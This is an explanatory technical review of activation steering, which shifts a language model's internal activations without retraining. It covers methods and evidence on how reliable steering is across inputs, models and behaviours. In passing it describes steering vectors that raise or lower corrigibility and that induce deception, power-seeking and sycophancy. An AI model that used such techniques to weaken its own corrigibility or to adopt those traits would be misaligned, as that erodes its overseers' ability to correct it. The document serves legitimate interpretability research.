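# Whether Shifting a Model's Internal Activations, Without Retraining, Reliably Changes Its Behaviour

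## Activations, steering vectors and what counts as retraining

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of calculations. The numbers each intermediate step produces are called activations. Activation steering means changing some of these numbers while a trained network runs, to change its behaviour. In a language model, adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations partway through the computation can make the generated text more cheerful or more likely to mention weddings. Steering does not change the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training that stay the same for every input, so removing the addition restores the original model exactly.

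*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two more familiar ways of adapting a trained model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations. Steering needs little data or computing power. It can also serve as an experiment, because if changing one internal quantity shifts behaviour as predicted, that is some evidence that the model uses that quantity. Steering's reliability has turned out to be harder to judge than the first demonstrations suggested, and it depends heavily on which activations people change and how they work out what change to make.

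### Layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers (Braun, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025).

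In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something and adds the result. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write this for layer ℓ as

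hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

where mₗ is the output of the multilayer perceptron and aₗⱼ is the output of the j-th attention head. The running total h is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the stream's value at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, and starts again with that token appended.

This additive design makes the stream easy to modify from outside. If an experimenter adds a vector after layer 13, it enters the stream in the same way as layer 13's own output, and every later layer computes from the sum. But the later layers are nonlinear, and attention spreads the change to later positions, so doubling the added vector does not necessarily double its effect on the output.

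### Adding, removing and replacing

Let h be the activation at some chosen layer and token position. The simplest perturbation is addition:

h → h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, which sets how much of v is added to the activations. A negative α shifts them in the opposite direction.

Another option is to remove whatever part of h lies along v. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula

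h → h − ((h·v) / (v·v)) v

in which the dot means multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding up the products. Afterwards h·v is zero, whatever it was before. The size of the change thus depends on the input, whereas addition applies the same shift to everything.

An experimenter can also replace h with h′, the activation saved from the matching place when the model ran on a different input. Researchers call this activation patching.

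A two-dimensional example shows how these operations differ. Suppose the activation is h = (1, 2) and the model is choosing between a target answer and a rival. The readout vector (1, −1) gives the margin between their scores, which is the first entry minus the second. The margin is 1 − 2 = −1, so the rival wins. Now take the steering vector v = (2, −1). Its dot product with the readout vector is 2 + 1 = 3, so h + αv has a margin of −1 + 3α, and the target wins once α exceeds 1/3. At α = 1, the activation is (3, 1) and the target wins by 2.

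Removing v changes nothing here, because h·v = 2 − 2 = 0 and h has no component along v to remove. So adding a direction can be effective even when removing it does nothing. Replacing h with a saved activation of (3, 1) gives the same result as adding v at full strength, though in a real model the saved activation would also bring along everything else it encodes about the other input. The strength needed depends on the input. One that starts at (0, 3) has a margin of −3 and needs α above 1, three times the threshold for h. The example makes steering look easier in one respect, because the answer comes directly from the steered activation, while in a real model that activation usually passes through many more layers first.

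### Where the vectors come from

The most widely used recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built on pairs of almost identical prompts. One of the behaviours they studied is a preference for small immediate rewards. A question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, labelled A and B. One copy of the prompt ends with the letter of the impatient answer, the other with the letter of the patient one. The model processes both copies, and the experimenter records the residual stream at the answer letter, subtracts the second activation from the first, and averages over the whole dataset:

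v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ the answer that shows the behaviour and yᵢ⁻ the answer that does not. The result is a mean-difference vector. The wording of the question is the same in both copies, so most of what it contributes should cancel. The letters themselves do not cancel within a pair. The impatient answer has to be A about as often as B, or the average will also contain the difference between two letters of the alphabet.

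Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at a single layer, at every token position after the user's prompt. They tried every layer and found that those near layer 13 worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model. In the 13-billion-parameter version, adding a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept changes from one's developers) at strength 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 on 50 held-out questions, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had much less effect. Adding it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, although it was meant to raise it, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56.

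*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for taking the mean. It proves that adding the mean difference brings the negative activations closer to their positive partners, measured by average squared distance, than adding any other constant vector. In two dimensions, let one pair go from (0, 1) to (3, 0) and another from (1, 2) to (2, 1). The differences are (3, −1) and (1, −1), and their mean is (2, −1), the v of the earlier example. Adding v moves the first negative activation one unit short of its partner and the second one unit too far.

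Im and Li compared the mean difference with the direction along which the differences vary most (their first principal component) and with the weights of a classifier trained to tell positive from negative activations. If every pair differed by the same vector, the mean would recover it, but the principal component would be undefined because the differences would not vary. In their tests on Llama 2 7B Chat, the mean difference performed best on all seven behaviours. For refusal, the average probability of the desired answer was 88% with the mean difference, 79% with the classifier and 64% with the principal component. But the theorem is about distances between activations and does not guarantee anything about what the model then writes.

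Function vectors are derived from tasks that a model picks up from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a capable model answers "slow", and Todd and colleagues looked for where the model stores the fact that the task is to give antonyms. First they averaged each attention head's output over many prompts demonstrating the task. Then they ran the model on prompts whose answers had been shuffled so that they no longer demonstrated the task, replaced one head's output with its saved average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They repeated this for every head and averaged the scores over tasks. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the ten highest-scoring heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

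Adding the function vector at the last token of a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way up the network, raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the plain average of the whole residual stream at that layer raised it to only 9.5%, so selecting the heads accounts for most of the gain. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model already answers correctly when it sees ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can elicit. The effect drops sharply when the vector is added at late layers, which Todd and colleagues take to mean that the vector triggers further computation and does not itself contain the answer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes another method, which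 selects the heads whose average output on the task differs most from their expected output at the same token in ordinary text, and adds up the differences.

A task vector does a similar job by replacement. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave a model several demonstrations followed by a dummy question and an arrow, and saved the activation at the arrow partway up the network. They then ran the model on a new question with no demonstrations and put the saved activation in at the same layer and position. The dummy question matters, because without it the saved activation might already contain information about the question under test. Over 18 simple tasks, this kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the model reached with the demonstrations in view. With neither demonstrations nor vector it reached only 10 to 20%. *Understanding Task Vectors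 in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that such a vector works like a single representative demonstration. (The name is a trap for readers, since an older line of research uses "task vector" for a difference between two sets of weights.)

All of these methods need someone to name the behaviour or task in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separate network, trained on a large number of a model's activations, that learns to rewrite each one as a sum

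h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ

where the d's are vectors in a learned dictionary, the z's say how much of each to use, and b is a constant. The dictionary has far more entries than h has numbers. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries at once, so for any given input nearly all the z's are zero. The hope is that each entry then corresponds to one recognisable feature, a property of the input or of the planned output that the model represents and uses. Usually another language model writes a short description of each entry from the texts in which it is active.

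To steer a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge, a researcher finds an entry with a matching description and uses its dictionary vector as v. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders this way, using a public set trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. Some researchers instead hold the entry's z at a chosen value. In both cases, the dictionary was trained to rebuild activations, which doesn't guarantee that adding one of its vectors will have the effect its label suggests.

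### Why a fixed direction might be enough

The usual reason to expect one vector to work for thousands of different prompts is the linear representation hypothesis, according to which features correspond to directions in activation space, combine by addition, and vary in intensity by scaling. The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

Under the hypothesis, one can split any activation into a part along a feature's direction f and a remainder, and the length of the part along f measures how strongly the feature is present. Adding αf changes that length but not the remainder. Braun gives two further conditions for clean steering. The direction must be the same across contexts, or a vector found on one kind of text will fail on another. Directions for different features must also be at right angles, or steering along one will change how strongly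 the others are present.

Braun distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately linear, from a strong version, that nearly all are, and considers the strong version almost certainly false for transformers. Ostermann and colleagues reply that steering needs only the weak version, as long as the approximate linearity is stable enough over a useful range. That seems logically right, but someone still has to find out which features are linear enough and over what range.

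### Two meanings of "without retraining"

When a paper describes steering as control without retraining, it may mean that the model's weights stay fixed, or it may make the stronger claim that nobody has optimised anything. Mean-difference vectors meet the first condition and nearly meet the second. Computing one takes only forward passes (ordinary runs of the model). Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor, compared with ten minutes on two for fine-tuning. But they also searched for the layer to use by trying every one and comparing results.

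Wu and colleagues also tested a vector that fits only the first description. It is added in the same way, but gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks, adjusts it step by step to make the desired responses more probable. This is training in the ordinary sense, even though the model's weights don't change. Sparse autoencoders fall in between, because building one means training an extra network, though not towards any particular behaviour.

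Optimisation-based methods came first. *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?* (2019) added extra terms to the hidden state of a frozen language model and optimised them until the model reproduced a given sentence. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used gradients from a small classifier to push a model's activations towards a topic or sentiment as it generated text. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced an approach without optimisation in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They subtracted the activations on one short prompt from those on another, such as "Hate" from "Love", and added the difference during generation. At the best layer, a vector for weddings got GPT-2-XL to write about them more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it. Later that year, Zou and colleagues presented a wider set of such techniques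 under the name representation engineering.

The line between changing activations and changing weights is thinner than the phrase suggests. Many layers compute Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b, the bias, is a fixed vector that training also sets. Adding αv to the output gives

Wh + b + αv = Wh + (b + αv)

which is the same layer with a different bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, make this the basis of a common framework for steering and fine-tuning, and Turner and colleagues had already compared their vectors to "virtual bias terms". The equivalence is exact when the vector goes in at every token position. Panickssery and colleagues add theirs only after the prompt, which amounts to a bias that switches on partway through the text.

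Editing the weights can also remove a direction. For a direction d of length 1, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives the edited matrix as W − ddᵀW, where ddᵀ projects a vector onto d. Applying this edit to every matrix that writes into the residual stream gives a model that needs no intervention while it runs. A constant offset cannot be built into W this way because it does not depend on the input, so a model that has no bias terms would need a bias added. Conversely, *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives steering vectors from weight changes learned in fine-tuning.

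A steering vector is still more restricted than a change to W, because it shifts every activation by the same amount, while the shift from a change to W depends on the input. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a steering vector also has only 4,096 adjustable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million for full fine-tuning of the layer. But a method with few parameters can still learn. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained input-dependent activation changes with 0.04% as many parameters as the model and came within a percentage point of full fine-tuning on average.

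The difference between a mean-difference vector and a fine-tuned bias, then, is how each is found. Gradient descent adjusts the bias to improve the model's output. The mean-difference vector is calculated only from how activations differ between two sets of text, without testing what the model does when the vector is added to its activations on a new prompt.

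## Consistency from one input to the next

Panickssery and colleagues reported the gain from their corrigibility vector as an average over 50 questions. That average could come from a similar rise on every question, or from large rises on some and falls on others. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the vector on a new prompt.

### What counts as reliable

Most studies of reliability use questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. They compare the scores, or logits, that the model gives the two answer tokens. If y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour and y⁻ is the other one, the model's leaning on question x is

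m(x) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

This is the margin from the earlier two-dimensional example. The effect of steering on that question is the change in m, written Δm(x).

Studies usually report the average Δm over a test set as their main result. This average does not measure how much Δm varies between inputs, or what share of inputs are anti-steerable, meaning that Δm is negative because the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer. Suppose one vector raises m by 1 on every question, while another raises it by 3 on two thirds of the questions and lowers it by 3 on the rest. Both have an average effect of 1, but a third of the questions are anti-steerable with the second vector. Reliability also depends on how much of the effect remains when someone rewords the prompt or adds new instructions around it.

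The vector can also vary depending on the examples used to compute it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measures this as "sample sensitivity", the standard deviation of the gain from steering across five vectors, each computed from a different set of 24 examples. A low value is desirable only if the average gain is high, because a vector that never works is also consistent.

### Why the same push has different results

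Even in a fully linear model, steering can change the answer on some inputs and not on others. In the earlier example, adding αv raises every margin by 3α. The activation (1, 2) has a margin of −1, so its answer flips once α exceeds 1/3, while (−3, 2) has a margin of −5 and needs α above 5/3. At α = 1, both margins rise by 3, but only the first answer flips.

The two inputs look even more different when the effect is measured in probabilities. With only two possible answers, the probability of the target is the sigmoid of the margin, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so the first input goes from 27% to 88% and the second from 0.7% to 12%. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) base a general account on this pattern. They treat steering as adding a constant, proportional to the steering strength, to the log-odds that the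 model assigns to a concept, whatever the input. Examples in the prompt add further evidence. They fitted their formula to Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of questions about personality and outlook. At steering strengths left out of the fit, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

A constant shift can't explain a reversed effect, though, because it raises every margin by the same 3α. For the same vector to raise the margin on one input and lower it on another, the response has to curve. Suppose the margin is f(x) = x(2 − x), where x is the activation's position along the steering direction. A shift of 1 starting from x = 0 raises the margin from 0 to 1, but the same shift starting from x = 1.5 lowers it from 0.75 to −1.25. Real models show signs of such curvature. *Curveball Steering* (2026), for instance, finds that the best local steering direction differs from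 one region of activation space to another.

Multiple-choice tests complicate this argument, because the intended answer, the one that shows the behaviour, is A on some questions and B on others. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the score of the intended answer and 2 to the score of A, each relative to the other answer. The effect is +3 when the intended answer is A and −1 when it is B. If the questions are split evenly between the two, half are anti-steerable, even though the average effect is positive and the vector does the same thing on every question. So a reversed effect in a multiple-choice test may reflect a preference for a letter rather than how the model represents the behaviour.

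Another false alarm comes from measuring one token's probability instead of the difference between two logits. Suppose three tokens start with logits 0, −1 and −4, and steering at strength α adds 0, α and 2α to them. The middle token's probability is 27% at α = 0, 58% at α = 2 and 12% at α = 5. Its logit keeps rising, but the third token's logit rises twice as fast and overtakes it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that in a simplified language model with linear logits, nearly every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls as α grows. The peak comes at a different strength in each context. They found the same pattern in experiments on eleven language models. A strength that is right for one prompt can therefore be past the peak for another, even when the logits change linearly with α.

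### The first systematic test

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure on a large scale how steering affects individual inputs. They tested mean-difference vectors on two main models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 datasets. Most of the datasets came from a collection of questions, about 1,000 per behaviour, that a language model had written to probe other models' opinions, personality and attitudes to risk. For each behaviour, they computed a vector from 40% of the questions and tested it on another 50%. They ran every test question at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to its logit differences. The slope of that line is the question's steerability.

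The slopes for every behaviour varied widely and included negative values. On several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. When steering worked well, as it did for willingness to accept a new goal no better or worse than the old one, the slopes formed a single cluster centred on a high value. When it worked badly, as it did for the preference for immediate rewards, the slopes often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero.

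A stray preference for one letter would produce two clusters, and Tan and colleagues found something like this. On many datasets the model was easier to steer towards the intended answer when that answer was A than when it was B, or the other way round. Where the answers were Yes and No, steering generally worked better towards Yes. These biases appeared even though they had balanced the letters and words in the data used to compute the vectors. Correcting for a model's usual bias towards one letter wouldn't help either, because that changes where m starts, not how far steering moves it. The biases explained a large part of the variation between inputs on some datasets, but on others most of it remained unexplained.

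Tan and colleagues repeated the search over layers for the behaviours where steering worked worst, and the same layer was almost always best. The choice of layer therefore does not explain the poor results.

Tan and colleagues then tested whether a vector computed under a neutral system message still worked when the user's message also contained an instruction for or against the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." In a harder version, they computed the vector under a system message that contradicted the instruction in the test prompt. Behaviours that steered well in the original setting mostly steered well in the changed ones, with a rank correlation across datasets of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The average effect was smaller after the change, especially for Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat better between settings in which the unsteered model behaved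 similarly. They point out that this is awkward because people mostly want steering to produce behaviour that the model does not already show.

Simple rewording seems to weaken steering less than contrary instructions do. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports on vectors that switch which external tool a model calls, such as a weather service. Rebuilding the vectors from paraphrases like "Is it raining in Tokyo?" left steering almost unchanged in three models, but rebuilding them from indirect requests like "Should I bring a jacket to Oslo?" weakened it.

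### Predicting which behaviours will steer

Tan and colleagues had shown that steering works much better for some behaviours than for others, but had not explained why. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in the activations used to compute the vector, and Braun's thesis extends the analysis. Both studies use 36 of the two-answer datasets and one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 questions to compute each vector and 500 to test it. They add the vector at layer 13 with strength 1.

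They first asked whether better source prompts would help. A prompt could include the answer letter, an instruction encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, five worked examples, or any combination of these. That makes seven types, because a prompt with none of the three would be identical in its positive and negative versions. All seven raised the average logit difference and none was clearly best. Each of them also moved between 29% and 43% of test questions in the wrong direction. For individual datasets the share ran from 3% to 50%. (These shares are not directly comparable with those of Tan and colleagues, who count an input as anti-steerable when its fitted slope is negative. With the curve f above, an input at x = 0.75 has a positive slope over strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, yet a shift of 1 lowers its margin by 0.5.)

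The seven prompt types gave quite different vectors for the same behaviour. The cosine similarity between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Yet a behaviour that steered well with one prompt type tended to steer well with the others. Braun concludes that the unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, and that better prompts can't remove it.

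Two measurements on the source activations predicted how well a behaviour would steer. One is directional agreement. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the positive and negative activations for question i, and s the steering vector, which is the mean of the Δᵢ. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity

(1/N) Σᵢ (Δᵢ · s) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖s‖)

where ‖s‖ is the length of s. The differences (3, −1) and (1, −1) from the earlier example have the mean (2, −1) and an agreement of 0.97. The differences (4, 1) and (0, −3) have the same mean but an agreement of only 0.60. The resulting steering vector is identical, though in the second case it describes neither pair well.

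The other predictor is how well the vector separates positive from negative activations. Braun and colleagues project every activation onto the line through the two group means and compute the discriminability index

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the projected positive and negative activations and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. If the means lie at 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

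Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ both went with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. These rank correlations were statistically significant, and the two predictors were also correlated with each other. Part of the link with effect size is nearly automatic, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which shortens their mean, the steering vector. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the best-steering datasets and more than four times as long in the worst. At a fixed strength of 1, the behaviours that steered poorly therefore got a smaller push. The link with anti-steerable inputs is more informative, because a shorter push in the same direction should not by itself reverse the effect.

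Braun also checked two simpler explanations for poor steering: too little data and uneven lengths among the individual differences. The vectors had enough data, since for most datasets 150 questions gave a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from 500. The lengths of the individual differences, relative to their average, varied no more in the datasets that steered badly. Their directions did vary, and Braun concluded that a constant shift is too simple an operation for some behaviours.

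### Is the behaviour or the vector at fault?

Some of Braun's own results are evidence against attributing everything to the behaviour. Source prompts with an instruction and no answer letter gave differences that agreed with one another far better, so ten questions were enough for a stable vector on most datasets, but these vectors steered no better. High agreement is therefore not sufficient for better steering, probably because the same instruction appears in every prompt and contributes the same difference each time, whether or not that difference controls the behaviour. The seven prompt types also succeeded on the same datasets but often on different questions, and for some pairs of types the correlation across questions was negative. If the behaviour's representation alone determined which inputs resist steering, the same inputs should resist every vector.

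Braun also found that a trained linear classifier could separate the positive and negative activations almost completely, even for behaviours that responded poorly to steering. This doesn't show whether those behaviours have a usable direction that the mean difference missed, because the classifiers were tested on the same 1,000 activations used to fit them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can split 1,000 points in almost any way.

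In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that the vector can be at fault. They kept the steering procedure fixed and changed only the activations used to build the vector. Their 20 target behaviours included mentioning coffee, writing with many emojis and refusing requests. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered ordinary questions in free text, and another model judged whether each answer was readable and showed the target behaviour. The table gives the average success rate for each choice of source text and of token position.

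| Source text | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Steering worked best with activations taken just before the model starts to answer, and worst with activations taken from text that displays the behaviour. Ye and colleagues infer that the useful signal lies in how the model prepares for the behaviour, not in its record of having shown it. Tasks such as giving antonyms allowed a cleaner test, because the task is finished once the answer appears. Here too, activations from before the answer steered far better than activations that included it.

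Even activations from the right moment contain a lot of information about the particular question. Ye and colleagues removed some of this by running the last question again without the instruction and examples that had set up the behaviour, then subtracting the resulting activations, a method they call tail subtraction. With vectors built by averaging, success on Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.60 with ordinary subtraction of negative examples to 0.86 with tail subtraction, and on Llama 3.1 8B from 0.35 to 0.55. These are the best scores from a search over layers and strengths, so someone who had to fix both in advance should expect lower scores.

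This seems to conflict with Braun's finding that the source prompt makes little difference, since Braun also read the activation just before the answer for some of the seven prompt types. Differences between the two experiments might explain the conflict. Braun always used strength 1 and layer 13, which earlier work had picked for vectors read at the answer letter, while Ye and colleagues searched for the best setting for each source. Braun also measured a choice between two tokens, while Ye and colleagues measured whole answers. Ye and colleagues report success rates, not effects on individual inputs, so it remains unknown whether their better vectors produce fewer anti-steerable inputs or just larger average effects.

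Evidence beyond Braun's one model also supports the claim that a constant shift suits some behaviours badly. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the model's final readout to activations from intermediate layers and measured how often it already gave the right next word. Over 24 closely matched pairs of concepts, the highest accuracy at any layer predicted how far a mean-difference vector could raise the target word's probability, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For questions about capital cities in Gemma 2 2B, the readout was right at most 28% of the time, while a small trained nonlinear network recovered every answer. A model can therefore hold information in a form the readout can't yet decode, and Billa argues that adding a mean difference fails in such cases. These results concern single words, however, and the correlation fell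 to 0.18 when the concepts came with different question formats and numbers of possible answers.

Multiple-choice data probably exaggerate the share of reversed effects because of the letter biases, but inconsistency also appears in free text, where *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) finds that some traits steer poorly. Increasing the strength doesn't help much. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful change in logit difference at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 moved nearly all of them, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

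Some of the variation can be predicted before steering. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) measured how consistently an unsteered model responded when users took opposite sides of a topic. This consistency correlated at 0.88 with the size of the steering effect over 25 topics, and at 0.84 over 12 new topics for which the researchers had made predictions in advance. The prediction for the ethics of zoos was much too high, at 72% compared with an actual effect of 24%.

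## Consistency across models, tasks and behaviours

Todd and colleagues did much of their work on function vectors with one model, GPT-J, and Panickssery and colleagues developed contrastive activation addition on two sizes of Llama 2. People working with a different model normally follow the same method but compute a new vector, because the new model's activations have different values and often a different number of dimensions. Sometimes the vector itself can be reused. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained on reasoning problems also work in other models of the same family. But most people reuse the method, which includes choices (which layer, what strength, how many attention heads) based on a particular model.

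### Function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. In each of the 11 tasks, the model had to give a word's antonym, a verb's past tense or a country's capital, or translate a word between English and French, Spanish, German or Italian, in either direction.

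Recovery is a model's accuracy with the vector inserted and no examples in the prompt, divided by its accuracy with five worked examples and no vector. A model that scores 80% with examples and 60% with the vector has a recovery of 75%. Dividing keeps a model's general weakness at a task from lowering the vector's score.

The researchers tried the vector at each layer for every model and task. With function vectors, they also varied the number of attention heads from 2 to 1,024 and the steering strength from 0.5 to 64, giving up to 2,048 settings in a model with 32 layers. The table shows the share of model and task combinations whose best recovery passed each threshold. The default settings are close to those of Todd and colleagues, with a strength of 1 and a fixed choice of head counts.

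| Method | Above 50% | Above 75% | Above 90% | Above 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Tuning helped a great deal, but after the full search, about a quarter of the combinations still had less than half the accuracy that five examples give. These figures also overstate how well steering works, because Da Silva and colleagues kept the highest score from the whole search. With only 50 test words per task and about two thousand attempts, a few settings will score well by luck.

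The results don't follow a clear pattern by model family. Task vectors worked fairly well in GPT-J on every task, as Hendel and colleagues had found, but failed on many tasks in Qwen 2 7B. Function vectors worked reasonably well in OLMo and OLMo 2 but erratically in Gemma 2, with especially poor results in the 27-billion-parameter version. Task vectors seem to work better in larger models, since all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more gave decent results. However, those seven are all Llama or Qwen models, and Gemma 2 was left out of the task-vector tests for technical reasons. On average, further training to follow instructions made function vectors work better and task vectors work worse.

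The best layer also differed widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Task vectors were particularly sensitive to the choice of layer. Their recovery was often high at the best layer but low when averaged over all layers, so using another model's best layer could lose most of the effect.

Function vectors also rely on the assumption that a small set of attention heads carries the task. This looks right for country capitals in GPT-J, where a vector built from 2 of the model's 448 heads did nearly as well as any larger one. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector had no effect on the same task until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and performance kept rising up to 512. When the vector includes half the model's heads, it is hard to say that the method has located anything. Translation out of English also tended to need more heads than the other tasks, and even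 then the vectors worked poorly in many models.

Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' designs, comparing numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, types of attention and several other properties, but found no clear pattern. The explanation may instead lie in the training data or training procedure, but public models differ in all of these at once, so comparing them cannot isolate a cause.

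They also tested DoLa, a method that people often group with steering although it does not shift activations. DoLa compares next-token predictions from an early layer and the last layer, and favours tokens whose probability rose most between the two. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of the first 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32%, and that of Pythia 6.9B from 23% to 26%. The other eight models gained little or nothing, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. The original DoLa paper had reported results only for the first Llama family.

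### Which behaviours respond

Most proposed uses of steering concern traits such as tone, personality or a tendency to deceive, which are less clearly defined than the right answer to a word-pair task. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, computed mean-difference vectors for 50 such behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and added them at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour.

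Personality traits such as extraversion scored highest, with an average of 90.8. Misaligned behaviours such as deception and power-seeking averaged 71.3, stock characters such as pirates and vegan advocates 67.1, and public figures such as Marie Curie 51.4. Results for formatting habits varied a lot. Steering worked well for double spacing, but it often did worse than a plain instruction at producing capital letters.

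Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge. To answer as Marie Curie, a model has to draw on facts about her life and work, and a vector that makes the text sound more like her does not retrieve them. The model had the facts, since it scored 89.1 on public figures when the prompt named the person to imitate.

This explanation is plausible for the public figures, which did worst throughout, but the rest of the ranking is less secure. In a separate experiment, Bas and Novak varied the steering strength from 1 to 20 and compared the highest score that each kind of behaviour reached. Stock characters and formatting habits had the highest peaks, and personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower, nearly the reverse of the order in the main comparison. A high trait score also doesn't mean the answer is usable, because the steered text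 averaged only 49 out of 100 for coherence.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown computed steering vectors for 36 preferences a user might have about a piece of writing. They used two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each preference, they tuned the layer and strength to express it as strongly as possible while keeping average coherence at 75 or above.

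Six preferences were among the ten most effective in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Six others were among the ten least effective in both, including rhyme, screenplay format, the third person and the style of a tweet. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that the model often uses anyway and that affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but a vector applied with equal strength at every token doesn't take account of where a line ends.

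Results for other preferences depended on the model. Steering towards emojis worked very well only in Qwen, and steering towards onomatopoeia only in Llama. When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent and Llama more often showed no effect.

The two studies seem to report conflicting results on capitals, although both used a version of Llama 3.1 8B. This is probably because their targets differed. Subbiah and colleagues wanted some words in capitals for emphasis, while Bas and Novak count their capitals among the more complex formatting rules. A label such as "style" or "formatting" is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular vector will work, and the exact wording of the target can matter more.

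### Separation as a predictor

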